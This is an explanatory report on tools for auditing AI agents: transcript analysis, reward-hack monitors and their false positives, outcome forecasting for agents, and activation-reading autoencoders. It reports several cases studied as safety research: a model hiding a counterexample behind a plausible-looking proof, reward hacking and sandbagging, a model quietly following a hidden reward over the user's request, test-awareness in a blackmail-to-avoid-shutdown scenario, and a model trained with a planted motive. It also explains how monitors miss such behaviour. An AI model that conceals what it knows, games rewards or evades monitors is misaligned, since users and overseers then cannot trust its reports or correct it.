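Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower on it than the older GPT-5 Codex, although both ran in the same software. Transluce's researchers used Docent to find the tasks where the newer model did worse, then compared its failed runs with the older model's successful ones.

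According to 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of the lab, they concluded that the newer model was running out of time rather than performing worse. It timed out in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older model. Neither model's instructions mentioned a time limit.

Timeouts rose by 20 points but the score fell by only 6.5. If every timeout counts as a failure, failures for other reasons must have fallen by 13.5 points. The newer model may have done better when it had time to finish, or the runs that timed out may have included many that would have failed anyway. Running the same tasks with a longer limit would help distinguish these explanations.

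Some of the limits were probably unreasonable. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes a revision that fixed 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, including some whose resource budgets were too tight for valid solutions to finish. The diagnosis changes what the lower score means, but the slowness still matters, because a user who needs quick results might reasonably prefer the older model.

### Analysis Plans: showing how a conclusion was reached

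Docent's users now usually ask a coding agent, such as Claude Code, to do the analysis, which is then itself a long agent run that somebody has to check. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that coding agents may misread data, make unjustified assumptions or pick examples that fit a misleading story, and that the final output doesn't reveal these mistakes.

Transluce introduced Analysis Plans in June 2026. A plan divides an analysis into query steps and reading steps. A query step selects or counts data and gives the same result every time. A reading step gives the selected data to a language model with a fixed prompt. The user can inspect each step and its results, and can require approval before any reading step runs.

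Transluce's *Analysis Plans* includes an example that finds common mistakes in 100 transcripts.

| Step | Type | What it does | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query | Selects 100 transcripts | 0 |
| 2 | Reading | Summarises the mistakes in each transcript | 100 |
| 3 | Query | Collects the summaries in one list | 0 |
| 4 | Reading | Sorts the summaries into 5–10 categories | 1 |

In another demonstration, Transluce's team looked for cheating on SWE-rebench, a test of whether agents can resolve recent software issues. The coding agent wrote a query that selected 200 successful runs and a reading step in which GPT-5.5 checked each one. The team found cheating in about 15 minutes. Readers can see from the query that any percentage would be a share of successful runs, not of all runs.

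The plan can also show what the reading model was not given. By default, the model receives the full messages of each run but not its score or other metadata. The user can instead send only part of a transcript, such as the last five messages. This costs less, but the model would miss a shortcut the agent took near the start.

Citations make a claim easier to check, but Transluce notes that a step can cite only what the plan passes directly into it. In the table's example, the last step can cite the summaries but not the original transcripts, so a user who doubts one of its categories has to go back through step 2. Citations are also less useful for checking a "no match" than a "match", because the model can't cite a passage it overlooked.

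Asking a language model how two traces differ can itself cause an error, because the model is likely to report a difference even if none exists. Transluce therefore recommends such comparisons only for suggesting hypotheses. To test whether one agent spends less time exploring files, for example, the user should have the model assess each transcript separately and then compare the results.

### Following behaviour through training

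Docent can also track behaviour during reinforcement learning by importing training runs with their rewards, applying the same judge to each run and counting the matches at each stage. Transluce's *Precisely understand complex AI behaviors* gives the example of plotting the number of reward hacks across training steps. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend, such as writing code that recognises the tests.

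Anthropic used Docent and its own conversation-analysis tool, Clio, to review samples of behaviour from several stages of training the Claude 4 models. The review found examples of reward hacking, as well as tasks that the developers had accidentally made impossible, where the model hid what it knew.

In one of them, Claude Opus 4 had to prove that an inequality holds for all real numbers x, y and z:

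6(xy + yz + zx) ≤ (x + y + z)(x + y + z + √(3(x² + y² + z²)))

In its reasoning text, the model tried x = y = z = −1, which makes the left side 18 and the right side 0, so the statement is false. The model considered telling the user, but its final reply gave a plausible-looking proof attempt and did not mention the counterexample.

An automatic proof checker would reject that attempt, but it would also reject an honest reply that contained no proof, so a curve of success rates could look the same in both cases. The reasoning text showed both that the task was faulty and that the model failed to disclose it. The reasoning was also mathematically correct in this case, so a reader could confirm the fault without trusting the model's account.

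### How well language models read traces

In early tests, language models were poor at locating errors in traces. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), people annotated the errors in 148 long traces. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% at finding and classifying these errors.

Who&When, another benchmark from 2025, consists of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Zhang, Yin and colleagues asked models to identify the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the decisive mistake occurred. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best method for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time. Part of the difficulty is that a failed run may have no single decisive mistake, as Ma and colleagues found when they reviewed labels of decisive mistakes for DoVer.

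These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because current models are far more capable than those of early 2025. But they show that finding the exact source of a failure is hard.

Models did much better when they only had to say whether a run contained a certain behaviour. The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research problems. METR tested how well other models could detect reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The best monitors achieved an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

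The labels in such tests contain errors too. METR did not review 8,229 of the runs that it presumed harmless, and it expects about 6% of those labels, or roughly 490, to be wrong. Some of a monitor's apparent false alarms may therefore be correct.

### How false positives distort a rare behaviour

The share of a monitor's warnings that are right depends heavily on how common the behaviour is, so an AUROC of 0.96 does not mean that 96% of them are right. METR also compared its monitors at a fixed false positive rate of 5%, where they wrongly flagged 5% of good runs. Suppose a judge with this rate detects 90% of cheating, and a developer applies it to 10,000 runs.

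| Runs with cheating | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of runs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 450 | 13.5% | 67% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 495 | 5.9% | 15% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 500 | 5.1% | 2% |

If the true rate is 1%, the judge makes cheating look almost six times as common as it is. At 0.1%, nearly every flag is a false alarm, and the result looks much the same as it would if no agent had cheated. If the developer knows the judge's error rates, a formula can correct the estimate:

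true rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

For the middle row, this gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, which is correct. However, the developer has to estimate the judge's error rates from runs that people have labelled. If the judge wrongly flags 10 of 200 good runs, its false positive rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. The corrected rate of cheating could then be from zero to more than 3%.

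Reading a sample of the flagged runs gives a better estimate. If the developer checks 100 of the 585 flagged runs at random and 15 involve real cheating, the full set probably contains about 90 cases. That puts the rate near 0.9% instead of 5.9%, though it still leaves out the ten cases the judge missed. Docent's links to the relevant passages make the checking much quicker.

False positives also make changes over time harder to detect. If the true rate of cheating doubles from 1% to 2% during training, the share of runs flagged rises only from 5.9% to 6.7%. The judge's error rate may change too, for instance if training alters the model's writing style. A developer who sees a trend should therefore check the judge against human labels from both early and late in training.

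The accuracy a judge needs depends on how it is used. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between flagging immediate problems and collecting data for further research. One confirmed case of a missing tool is enough to justify fixing the environment, and the only harm from false alarms is the time spent dismissing them. Claiming that one model cheats more than another requires measuring the judge's error rates. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a joint paper with UK AISI and other evaluators that recommends designing and validating each transcript scanner in repeated rounds. The paper uses Inspect Scout, an open-source alternative to Docent.

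### Access to the records

A thorough search is of limited use if the developer has withheld the most revealing runs. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

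Transluce, which developed Docent, is also one of four outside organisations that examine OpenAI's systems as embedded assessors. OpenAI announced the agreements with Transluce, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire in November 2026. The assessors publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The kind of record an assessor receives also affects what they can find. An assessor who saw only Claude's final reply to the impossible theorem would have seen a failed proof, with no sign that its reasoning had identified the theorem as false. An Analysis Plan can link every claim to the runs behind it, but it can't show runs or reasoning text that the assessor never received.

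## EvoBelief and predictive guardrails: forecasting an action's result before taking it

EvoBelief is software that records a forecast of what a language-model agent's next action will lead to, compares it with what happens, and turns the mistakes into a list of tested rules. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) developed the system at Amazon and Tulane University and describe it in *EvoBelief*. Searching old traces with a tool like Docent can show what an agent did, but often not what it expected, because most agents don't have to say what they expect.

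Researchers call a system that makes such forecasts a world model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) defines a text world model as one that describes the next state in writing, given the current state and a possible action. Some models describe the whole state, such as everything a terminal will print. Others describe only the change, which suits web pages, where one click may alter a few items on a long page. Most forecasts in this section cover only the next step, whereas a belief map adds up the states a Q-learner expects over its whole future.

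### What EvoBelief records before an action

EvoBelief uses the same language model as both actor and predictor. The actor proposes an action, and the predictor forecasts the result of that action and of some alternatives, without recommending any of them. The table shows the main fields of a forecast, with possible entries for a task in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. The agent is holding a mug at a countertop and proposes to cool it with a fridge across the room.

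| Field | What it records | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome | The result in words | The mug becomes cool |
| Observable change | What the next observation should show | Mug 3 is cool |
| Feasibility | Feasible, blocked or unknown | Feasible |
| Effect on the goal | Advances, neutral, conflicts or unknown | Advances |
| Critical unknown | A missing fact that matters | None |
| Rules cited | Learned rules that support the forecast | None |

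A comparison agent without learned rules made this forecast in a real run. The simulator returned "Nothing happens", and the agent never recovered. EvoBelief had learned from earlier tasks with bread and lettuce that cooling works only if the agent is holding the object and standing at the open fridge. It predicted that the action would have no effect, sent its agent to the fridge first, and finished the task in ten decisions.

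The predictor receives rules to cite in only one of the four test environments. In the others, code finds the rules that apply and works out their consequences. Whenever a rule changes an action, EvoBelief records the rule, the forecast or plan it changed, and the result.

### How outcomes count for or against a rule

Each rule states that an action taken under a particular condition has a particular observable result. EvoBelief proposes a rule when a forecast is wrong, or when a missing fact would change the agent's next decision. Later events can support the rule or count against it. They are inconclusive if the condition was not met or the result was not visible.

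In most of the environments, a new rule cannot guide the agent's ordinary decisions until it has support from at least two different objects in two different episodes. At least one of these cases must be independent of any decision the rule influenced. When counterexamples appear, EvoBelief first narrows the rule to the situations where it still has support. If too little support remains, the rule loses its influence, and if repeated counterexamples leave it with none, EvoBelief retires it.

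A language model may report whether a forecast matched the result, but code decides whether the comparison counts as evidence. The code:

- ignores failures of the surrounding software, such as a command it could not parse
- requires a mismatch to appear in the environment's own output, not just in the agent's summary
- counts all the measurements from one experiment as a single test
- refuses to count a success as independent support if the rule itself led to the action.

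Without such checks, a model could treat its own mistaken summary as evidence, or make a rule look well tested by counting the same success several times.

The code can also be wrong. An early version for a plant-growing task retired a correct rule because nothing had grown in a patch of soil. Growth also required a seed, and the agent's observations did not show whether the soil contained one. The revised version counts a missing plant as evidence against the rule only after the agent has planted a seed and waited long enough for it to grow.

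### Reading the rules as a learning record

EvoBelief never overwrites its evidence, and every change in a rule's status links to the observations that caused it. A developer can therefore see what the system learned and why.

The table shows one run in MiniGrid, a grid world in which the agent must unlock a door. The blue key works for the first 20 episodes, then only the green key works. The agent gets no warning of the switch.

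| Episode | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| 5 | An experiment supports a rule that the blue key opens the door, but EvoBelief retires the rule within three decisions because it ignores whether the door is locked |
| 6 | A more precise rule replaces it and guides the agent's plans through episode 20 |
| 21–22 | The rule fails in both episodes, and EvoBelief stops relying on the earlier evidence |
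| 24 | The agent succeeds again, using experiments and its ordinary choices |
| 26 | An experiment supports a new rule for the green key |

In one ALFWorld test, the whole record contained only eight rules after 134 tasks, so a person could easily read it. Six MiniGrid runs produced 220 rules in 2,185 versions, and a reader would need a search tool to use them. The rules may also explain little of what an agent does. In 90 tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, they guided only 14 actions, while 424 actions were experiments. When no rule applies, the agent relies on the language model's own knowledge, which the record does not show.

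### EvoBelief's results

Wang and colleagues compared EvoBelief with a version that had the same actor and predictor but no learned rules. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version completed.

| Environment | Language model | Without learned rules | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5 | 66.4 |
| ALFWorld | GPT-5.4 | 44.8 | 76.1 |
| ScienceWorld | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.7 | 64.4 |
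| ScienceWorld | GPT-5.4 | 53.3 | 71.1 |
| MiniGrid, new layouts | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3 | 69.6 |

The MiniGrid gap is so large partly because these tasks contradict what a language model would normally predict. In an easier version, the agent without learned rules solved about half the tasks and EvoBelief about 80%. When both agents could also look up past events, EvoBelief's advantage on ALFWorld shrank to 11 points with Haiku and 22 with GPT-5.4, so ordinary memory provides some of the same benefit.

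These comparisons test the whole system, including its experiments, so they do not isolate the value of the forecasts. In a separate test of 1,500 transitions per environment, the rules raised the share of forecasts that exactly matched the new state from 65.7% to 76.1% on ALFWorld and from 60.1% to 64.1% on ScienceWorld.

The strict evidence requirement made little difference on MiniGrid. The agent solved 69.6% of tasks with it and 68.3% when a rule could take effect after a single supporting case. MiniGrid is deterministic, so one test is already very informative. Requiring more evidence may matter more where results vary by chance.

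Chance also made rules harder to find. In Reactor Lab, the agent had to work out how a property of a crystal determined a reactor's frequency. In one successful case, EvoBelief predicted 3,309.5 Hz for a crystal it had not yet tried, and the reactor started at 3,310 Hz. EvoBelief completed 17 of 24 tasks, while three other agents completed none. But it failed all five tasks in which random background radiation obscured the relevant property.

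### WorldEvolver: withholding doubtful forecasts

In EvoBelief, the actor never sees the forecasts, and code uses them to decide whether to replace its action. WorldEvolver shows forecasts to the agent and lets it reconsider. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, designed it to pass on only forecasts in which the language model has enough confidence. They compute confidence from the probability the model gave to each of the n tokens in its forecast:

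confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a forecast had only two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its confidence would be √0.36 = 0.6. WorldEvolver would withhold it if the threshold were 0.7. Confidence measures how predictable the wording was to the model, so a forecast can score highly and still be wrong.

WorldEvolver improves its forecasts by looking up similar past actions and drawing rules from its mistakes. A new rule starts with a score of 1, which rises when later observations support the rule and falls when they contradict it. The rule can influence forecasts immediately, whereas EvoBelief requires more evidence first.

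With Gemma-4-26B, these additions raised the share of exactly correct forecasts on ALFWorld from 3.6% to 52.9%. Task success improved much less. One Gemma agent completed 26.1% of tasks within five attempts with forecasts and 23.9% without them. With GPT-5.4-mini, forecasts helped in two of four settings and hurt in the other two, and all four differences could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a wrong forecast reduces success only if it leads to a harmful action that the agent cannot correct. When they cleared WorldEvolver's memory before each sequence of actions, exact forecasts on ScienceWorld fell from 51.6% to 20.7%. In a related test, clearing the memory before each task lowered task success by only about one point, though the agent could still learn between its five attempts at the same task.

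### Scoring stated probabilities

EvoBelief's forecasts describe results in words. If an agent states a probability instead, people can check its calibration: actions to which it gives a 70% chance should succeed about 70% of the time. The Brier score, from a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier, measures how far such forecasts are from the outcomes:

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated probability, and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better, and an agent that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

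Suppose an agent gives ten actions a 90% chance of success and six succeed. Each success adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each failure adds 0.9² = 0.81:

(6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33

If it had said 60% each time, its score would have been

(6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24

Honest probabilities give the best expected score. If the true chance of success is p, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². Only the second term depends on the agent's forecast, c, and it is zero when c equals p. In the example, overconfidence adds (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 to the expected score.

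*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a forecaster can be calibrated while giving nearly the same answer every time. Giving all ten actions a 60% chance of success would not help an operator decide which to check. Suppose the agent instead gave five actions an 80% chance, of which four succeeded, and the other five a 40% chance, of which two succeeded. It would still be calibrated, but its score would improve to 0.20 and the operator would know which actions were riskier.

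*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trains agents with a reward of 1 − (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated chance of completing the whole task and y is the actual outcome. On ALFWorld, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could often recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail. It had more difficulty telling which of several attempts at the same task would fail, which is what an operator needs to know when deciding whether to stop a particular run.

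Such confidence may also reflect how long the agent has been working. In tests on recorded runs, a simple predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did at least as well as the trained agent's confidence in two of three environments.

### When predictive guardrails fail to help

A predictive guardrail forecasts whether an action will cause harm, then warns the agent or blocks the action. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) compares three conditions. In the first, the agent had no outside forecasts. In the second, it could request a forecast and could ignore it. In the third, the enforced condition, the guardrail checked proposed actions and blocked those with too high a predicted risk, and the agent had to revise them.

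The researchers tested four acting models on HarnessAudit, which consists of digital tasks with limits on tools and information, and IS-Bench, which simulates household tasks with physical hazards. Each model also wrote its own forecasts in a separate call. The HarnessAudit columns show scores out of 100, and the last column shows the percentage of household tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

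| Acting model | Forecasts | HarnessAudit safety | HarnessAudit completion | IS-Bench safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 76.8 | 83.6 | 23.0 |
| | Optional | 73.4 | 84.4 | 24.2 |
| | Enforced | 85.1 | 82.4 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | None | 69.5 | 88.1 | 20.4 |
| | Optional | 70.1 | 88.2 | 20.0 |
| | Enforced | 72.2 | 88.2 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | None | 64.4 | 85.7 | 28.3 |
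| | Optional | 62.5 | 84.2 | 28.9 |
| | Enforced | 74.5 | 77.3 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | None | 72.5 | 89.8 | 27.5 |
| | Optional | 75.1 | 83.3 | 22.0 |
| | Enforced | 78.3 | 85.2 | 26.0 |

Enforced forecasts raised every model's HarnessAudit safety score by 3 to 10 points, but GLM and GPT completed less of their work. On IS-Bench, only Gemini clearly improved. Enforcement also increased token use about sixfold on HarnessAudit and threefold on IS-Bench.

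Small differences in the table mean little. For example, GPT's safe success on IS-Bench was 5.5 points lower when forecasts were available, but GPT never requested one, so the forecasts themselves cannot have caused the drop.

Agents often didn't use optional forecasts. They requested at least one in 25–47% of HarnessAudit runs and in at most 16% of IS-Bench runs. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) likewise found that many agents were reluctant to use forecasting tools, especially those with more capable models. On HarnessAudit, agents usually changed their next proposed action after a forecast, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was only 0–20%.

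The forecasts were also unreliable. Zhao and colleagues asked seven models to predict which actions in recorded runs would break a safety rule. Several missed many more violations when they had to look beyond the next action, even though their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy can hide this problem because most actions are safe, so a model that never warns would still score well.

The researchers tested whether the content of the forecasts mattered by changing what the guardrail returned. The table shows the results for Qwen on HarnessAudit.

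| Forecast | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal, enforced | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Risk judgement reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a separate copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Replacing the explanation did not remove the safety gain. The guardrail kept its original risk judgement and could still block actions, so blocking alone may have made the agent safer. With Gemini, replacing the explanation with unrelated text lowered both scores, so its explanations may have been useful. Reversing the judgement gave the best safety score because the agent completed very little work.

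Trying each action in a copy of the environment gave the guardrail a real result instead of a guess, but some violations remained. Even if one action is safe, later ones may not be.

In one run, an agent prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast before filing it. The forecast gave a risk of zero, and the agent cited this as a reason to proceed. The benchmark then recorded an access violation. The forecast gave false reassurance, but it did not necessarily cause the violation, since the agent might have filed the report anyway.

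In another, an agent was about to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulator did not allow that. The strip was still on when the agent proposed pouring again, but the predictor estimated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

### Showing the forecast to a person

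Forecasts can also help a person decide whether to approve an action, as the projections in the IMPACT experiments may have done. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks to send the file. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what the file contains.

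The interface shows the user's original instruction alongside the expected consequence, with links to the earlier steps that support the forecast. In a study of 80 people and 960 decisions, reviewers approved 24.2% of unsafe requests with this interface, 32.5% with a log containing the same facts in time order, and 55% with an ordinary approval prompt. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower with the interface than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Most of the improvement over the ordinary prompt came from the extra information, which the log also provided.

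### What the agent itself expected

The forecasts in Hossain and colleagues' interface come from a separate monitor that does not use the agent's account of its actions. This makes the forecasts harder for a compromised agent to distort, but they don't show what the agent expected. The same is true of *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a small, separate model to predict the output of machine-learning programs written by an agent. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs. When confidence is low, the system runs the program instead.

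EvoBelief and WorldEvolver come closer to showing the agent's own expectation, because the same language model proposes the action and forecasts its result. But the model makes the forecast in a separate call after drafting the action, so the forecast may differ from the expectation that led to the draft.

A prediction that the agent writes in its reasoning before it acts is more direct evidence. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained a model to predict how environments would respond to single actions, then tested it as an agent on Terminal-Bench. In steps where its reasoning included an explicit prediction, the prediction matched the real result 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9% before this training. The benchmark score rose from 33.3% to 39.6%.

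In one task, a mail server rejected messages to a mailing list because it did not recognise the address. Before training, the model predicted that changing the mail routing would fix the problem, and kept adjusting the routing until it ran out of time. After training, it predicted that the server would check the address before using the routing, and changed the list of accepted addresses instead. A developer reading the earlier run could have traced the failed commands to the wrong prediction.

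However, the 78.3% covers only steps where the model made an optional prediction, and the two versions may have predicted different things. Like any other reasoning text, a stated prediction may also be unfaithful, unless replacing it changes the agent's command.

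## Natural language autoencoders: reading a model's activations as text

Reading a language model's reasoning text is the easiest way to see what it plans to do, but a model can also work things out in its activations without writing them down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for translating activations into short English descriptions. The company has used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release.

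### What reasoning text leaves out

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why reasoning text can be informative. First, hard tasks require models to write out some of their reasoning. While a model computes a single token, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a later layer's result in an earlier layer, the model has to write it down, so a long enough chain of steps must pass through the text. Second, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Some models that misbehaved in tests first wrote phrases such as "Let's hack".

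Neither reason guarantees that a model's written reasoning is complete. The model can do a short calculation entirely in its activations, and even on a hard task the written reasoning may leave out the part that matters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted errors into it. The answer often stayed the same, so it had not depended on those steps. In other experiments, a hint in the prompt changed the answer but never appeared in the written reasoning.

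Reasoning text is still worth reading. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read it did better than monitors that saw only a model's actions, and that longer reasoning usually revealed more. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from two imperfect proxies that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are already weakening.

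### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an autoencoder from three copies of one language model:

1. The target model is the one under study, and its weights stay fixed. It reads a text, and the researchers record its activation at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
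2. The verbalizer receives this activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt. It writes a description made up of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation, h, and the reconstruction, ĥ:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favours the ones with the smallest errors. GlyphBench's training method compares a group of games in a similar way.

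Nothing in the loss requires the description to be readable, and in some early runs it turned into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train the verbalizer and reconstructor on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they prompt to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to this style. The descriptions are fluent because the verbalizer learned to imitate Claude's summaries, so their fluency is not evidence that they are accurate.

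The score for an autoencoder is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. The formula has the same form as the r² score for AlphaZero's probes. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. Scores were typically 0.3–0.4 after the training on summaries and reached 0.6–0.8 for the finished autoencoders for three Claude models.

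### Planning a rhyme

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

To test whether this plan affected the rhyme, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction, Δ. They then added this direction to the model's activation at the line break:

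h ← h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. Once α was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

This is the same kind of evidence as replacing Texas with California in the earlier example. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change may simply have made the model more likely to write that word.

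A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions to the model included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice, but say it may have represented the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, not a belief about the reward.

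### Tracing a fault to the training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five of these transcripts. The descriptions referred to the language of the reply long before the model began writing in it, and rarely referred to other foreign languages. In one prompt, references to Russian appeared before the word "vodka". The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

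The model seemed to be treating these users as non-native English speakers. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply. They later found such examples in the data.

This is the most useful result for debugging because the researchers could check the data without assuming the descriptions were true. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would be a stronger test of whether they caused the problem.

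### Signs that a model suspected a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave differently than it would in real use. Claude sometimes writes that it suspects a test, but it may also suspect one without writing it down. In one simulation, Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and chose not to. In the transcript Anthropic shows, Claude's written reasoning didn't mention any suspicion, but a description of its activations included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

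To measure how common such signs were, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 tokens at random from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each token. They used a second language model to classify whether each description referred to a test, and flagged any transcript with at least one that did. Two researchers classified 186 descriptions by hand, and their labels matched the second model's on 97% of them.

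Anthropic reports that this method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, although Claude voiced no suspicion in them. It flagged 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, but under 1% of the real Claude.ai conversations studied.

A single flagged description is enough to flag a whole transcript, so errors add up. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.5% of descriptions at random, it would flag 1 − 0.995⁵⁰ = 22% of transcripts with 50 descriptions each. The judge flagged too few real conversations for random errors to be that common, but it could make more errors on transcripts that resemble tests.

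The researchers also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic. The rate of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in every test, though several of the differences were within the noise. In six tests, they pushed the model's activations towards or away from those produced by a prompt stating that it was being tested, and the rate rose or fell as expected.

These checks show that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that the difference may be the artificial style of the prompts or the format of a benchmark. The description "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as a sign of suspicion, but a model could recognise a familiar type of problem without concluding that it is being tested.

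The percentages also don't reliably show how strongly or how often the model suspected a test. In the blackmail simulation, Claude voiced suspicion more often than the descriptions revealed it, partly because a short passage can easily fall outside the 50 tokens taken from a response of several thousand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions. For instance, a developer could use it to choose the more realistic of two versions of a test.

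### Finding a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the autoencoder on the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden goal of exploiting its scorers' biases. Its training included documents about a fictional Oxford study, which described 52 such biases. It had learned to act on 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes.

An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the single motive behind the model's odd habits. It could question the model and, in some attempts, use the autoencoder or other tools. When the agent had no access to the training data, it found the motive in 12–15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in under 3% of attempts without the autoencoder. In a typical successful attempt, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found autoencoder descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases in scoring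 models.

The difference is large, but most attempts still failed. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report. The auditor would then need a way to tell correct reports from wrong ones.

The auditor also had help that a real investigation might lack. The autoencoder read a layer near the middle of the network, where earlier research had found activity related to the planted motive. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but not the idea that connected them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read.

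The scoring may also have favored the autoencoder. The researchers revised an earlier set of criteria to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which the autoencoder provides. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the fictional study, they did well without the autoencoder.

### Why a false description can reconstruct well

A description only has to identify an activation for the reconstructor to reproduce it. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description with two claims: that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the second could be false or missing without affecting the score.

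False details can improve a reconstruction. One description of a passage about Korean history named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a historical source that the passage did not mention, but the name still pointed the reconstructor towards the right subject.

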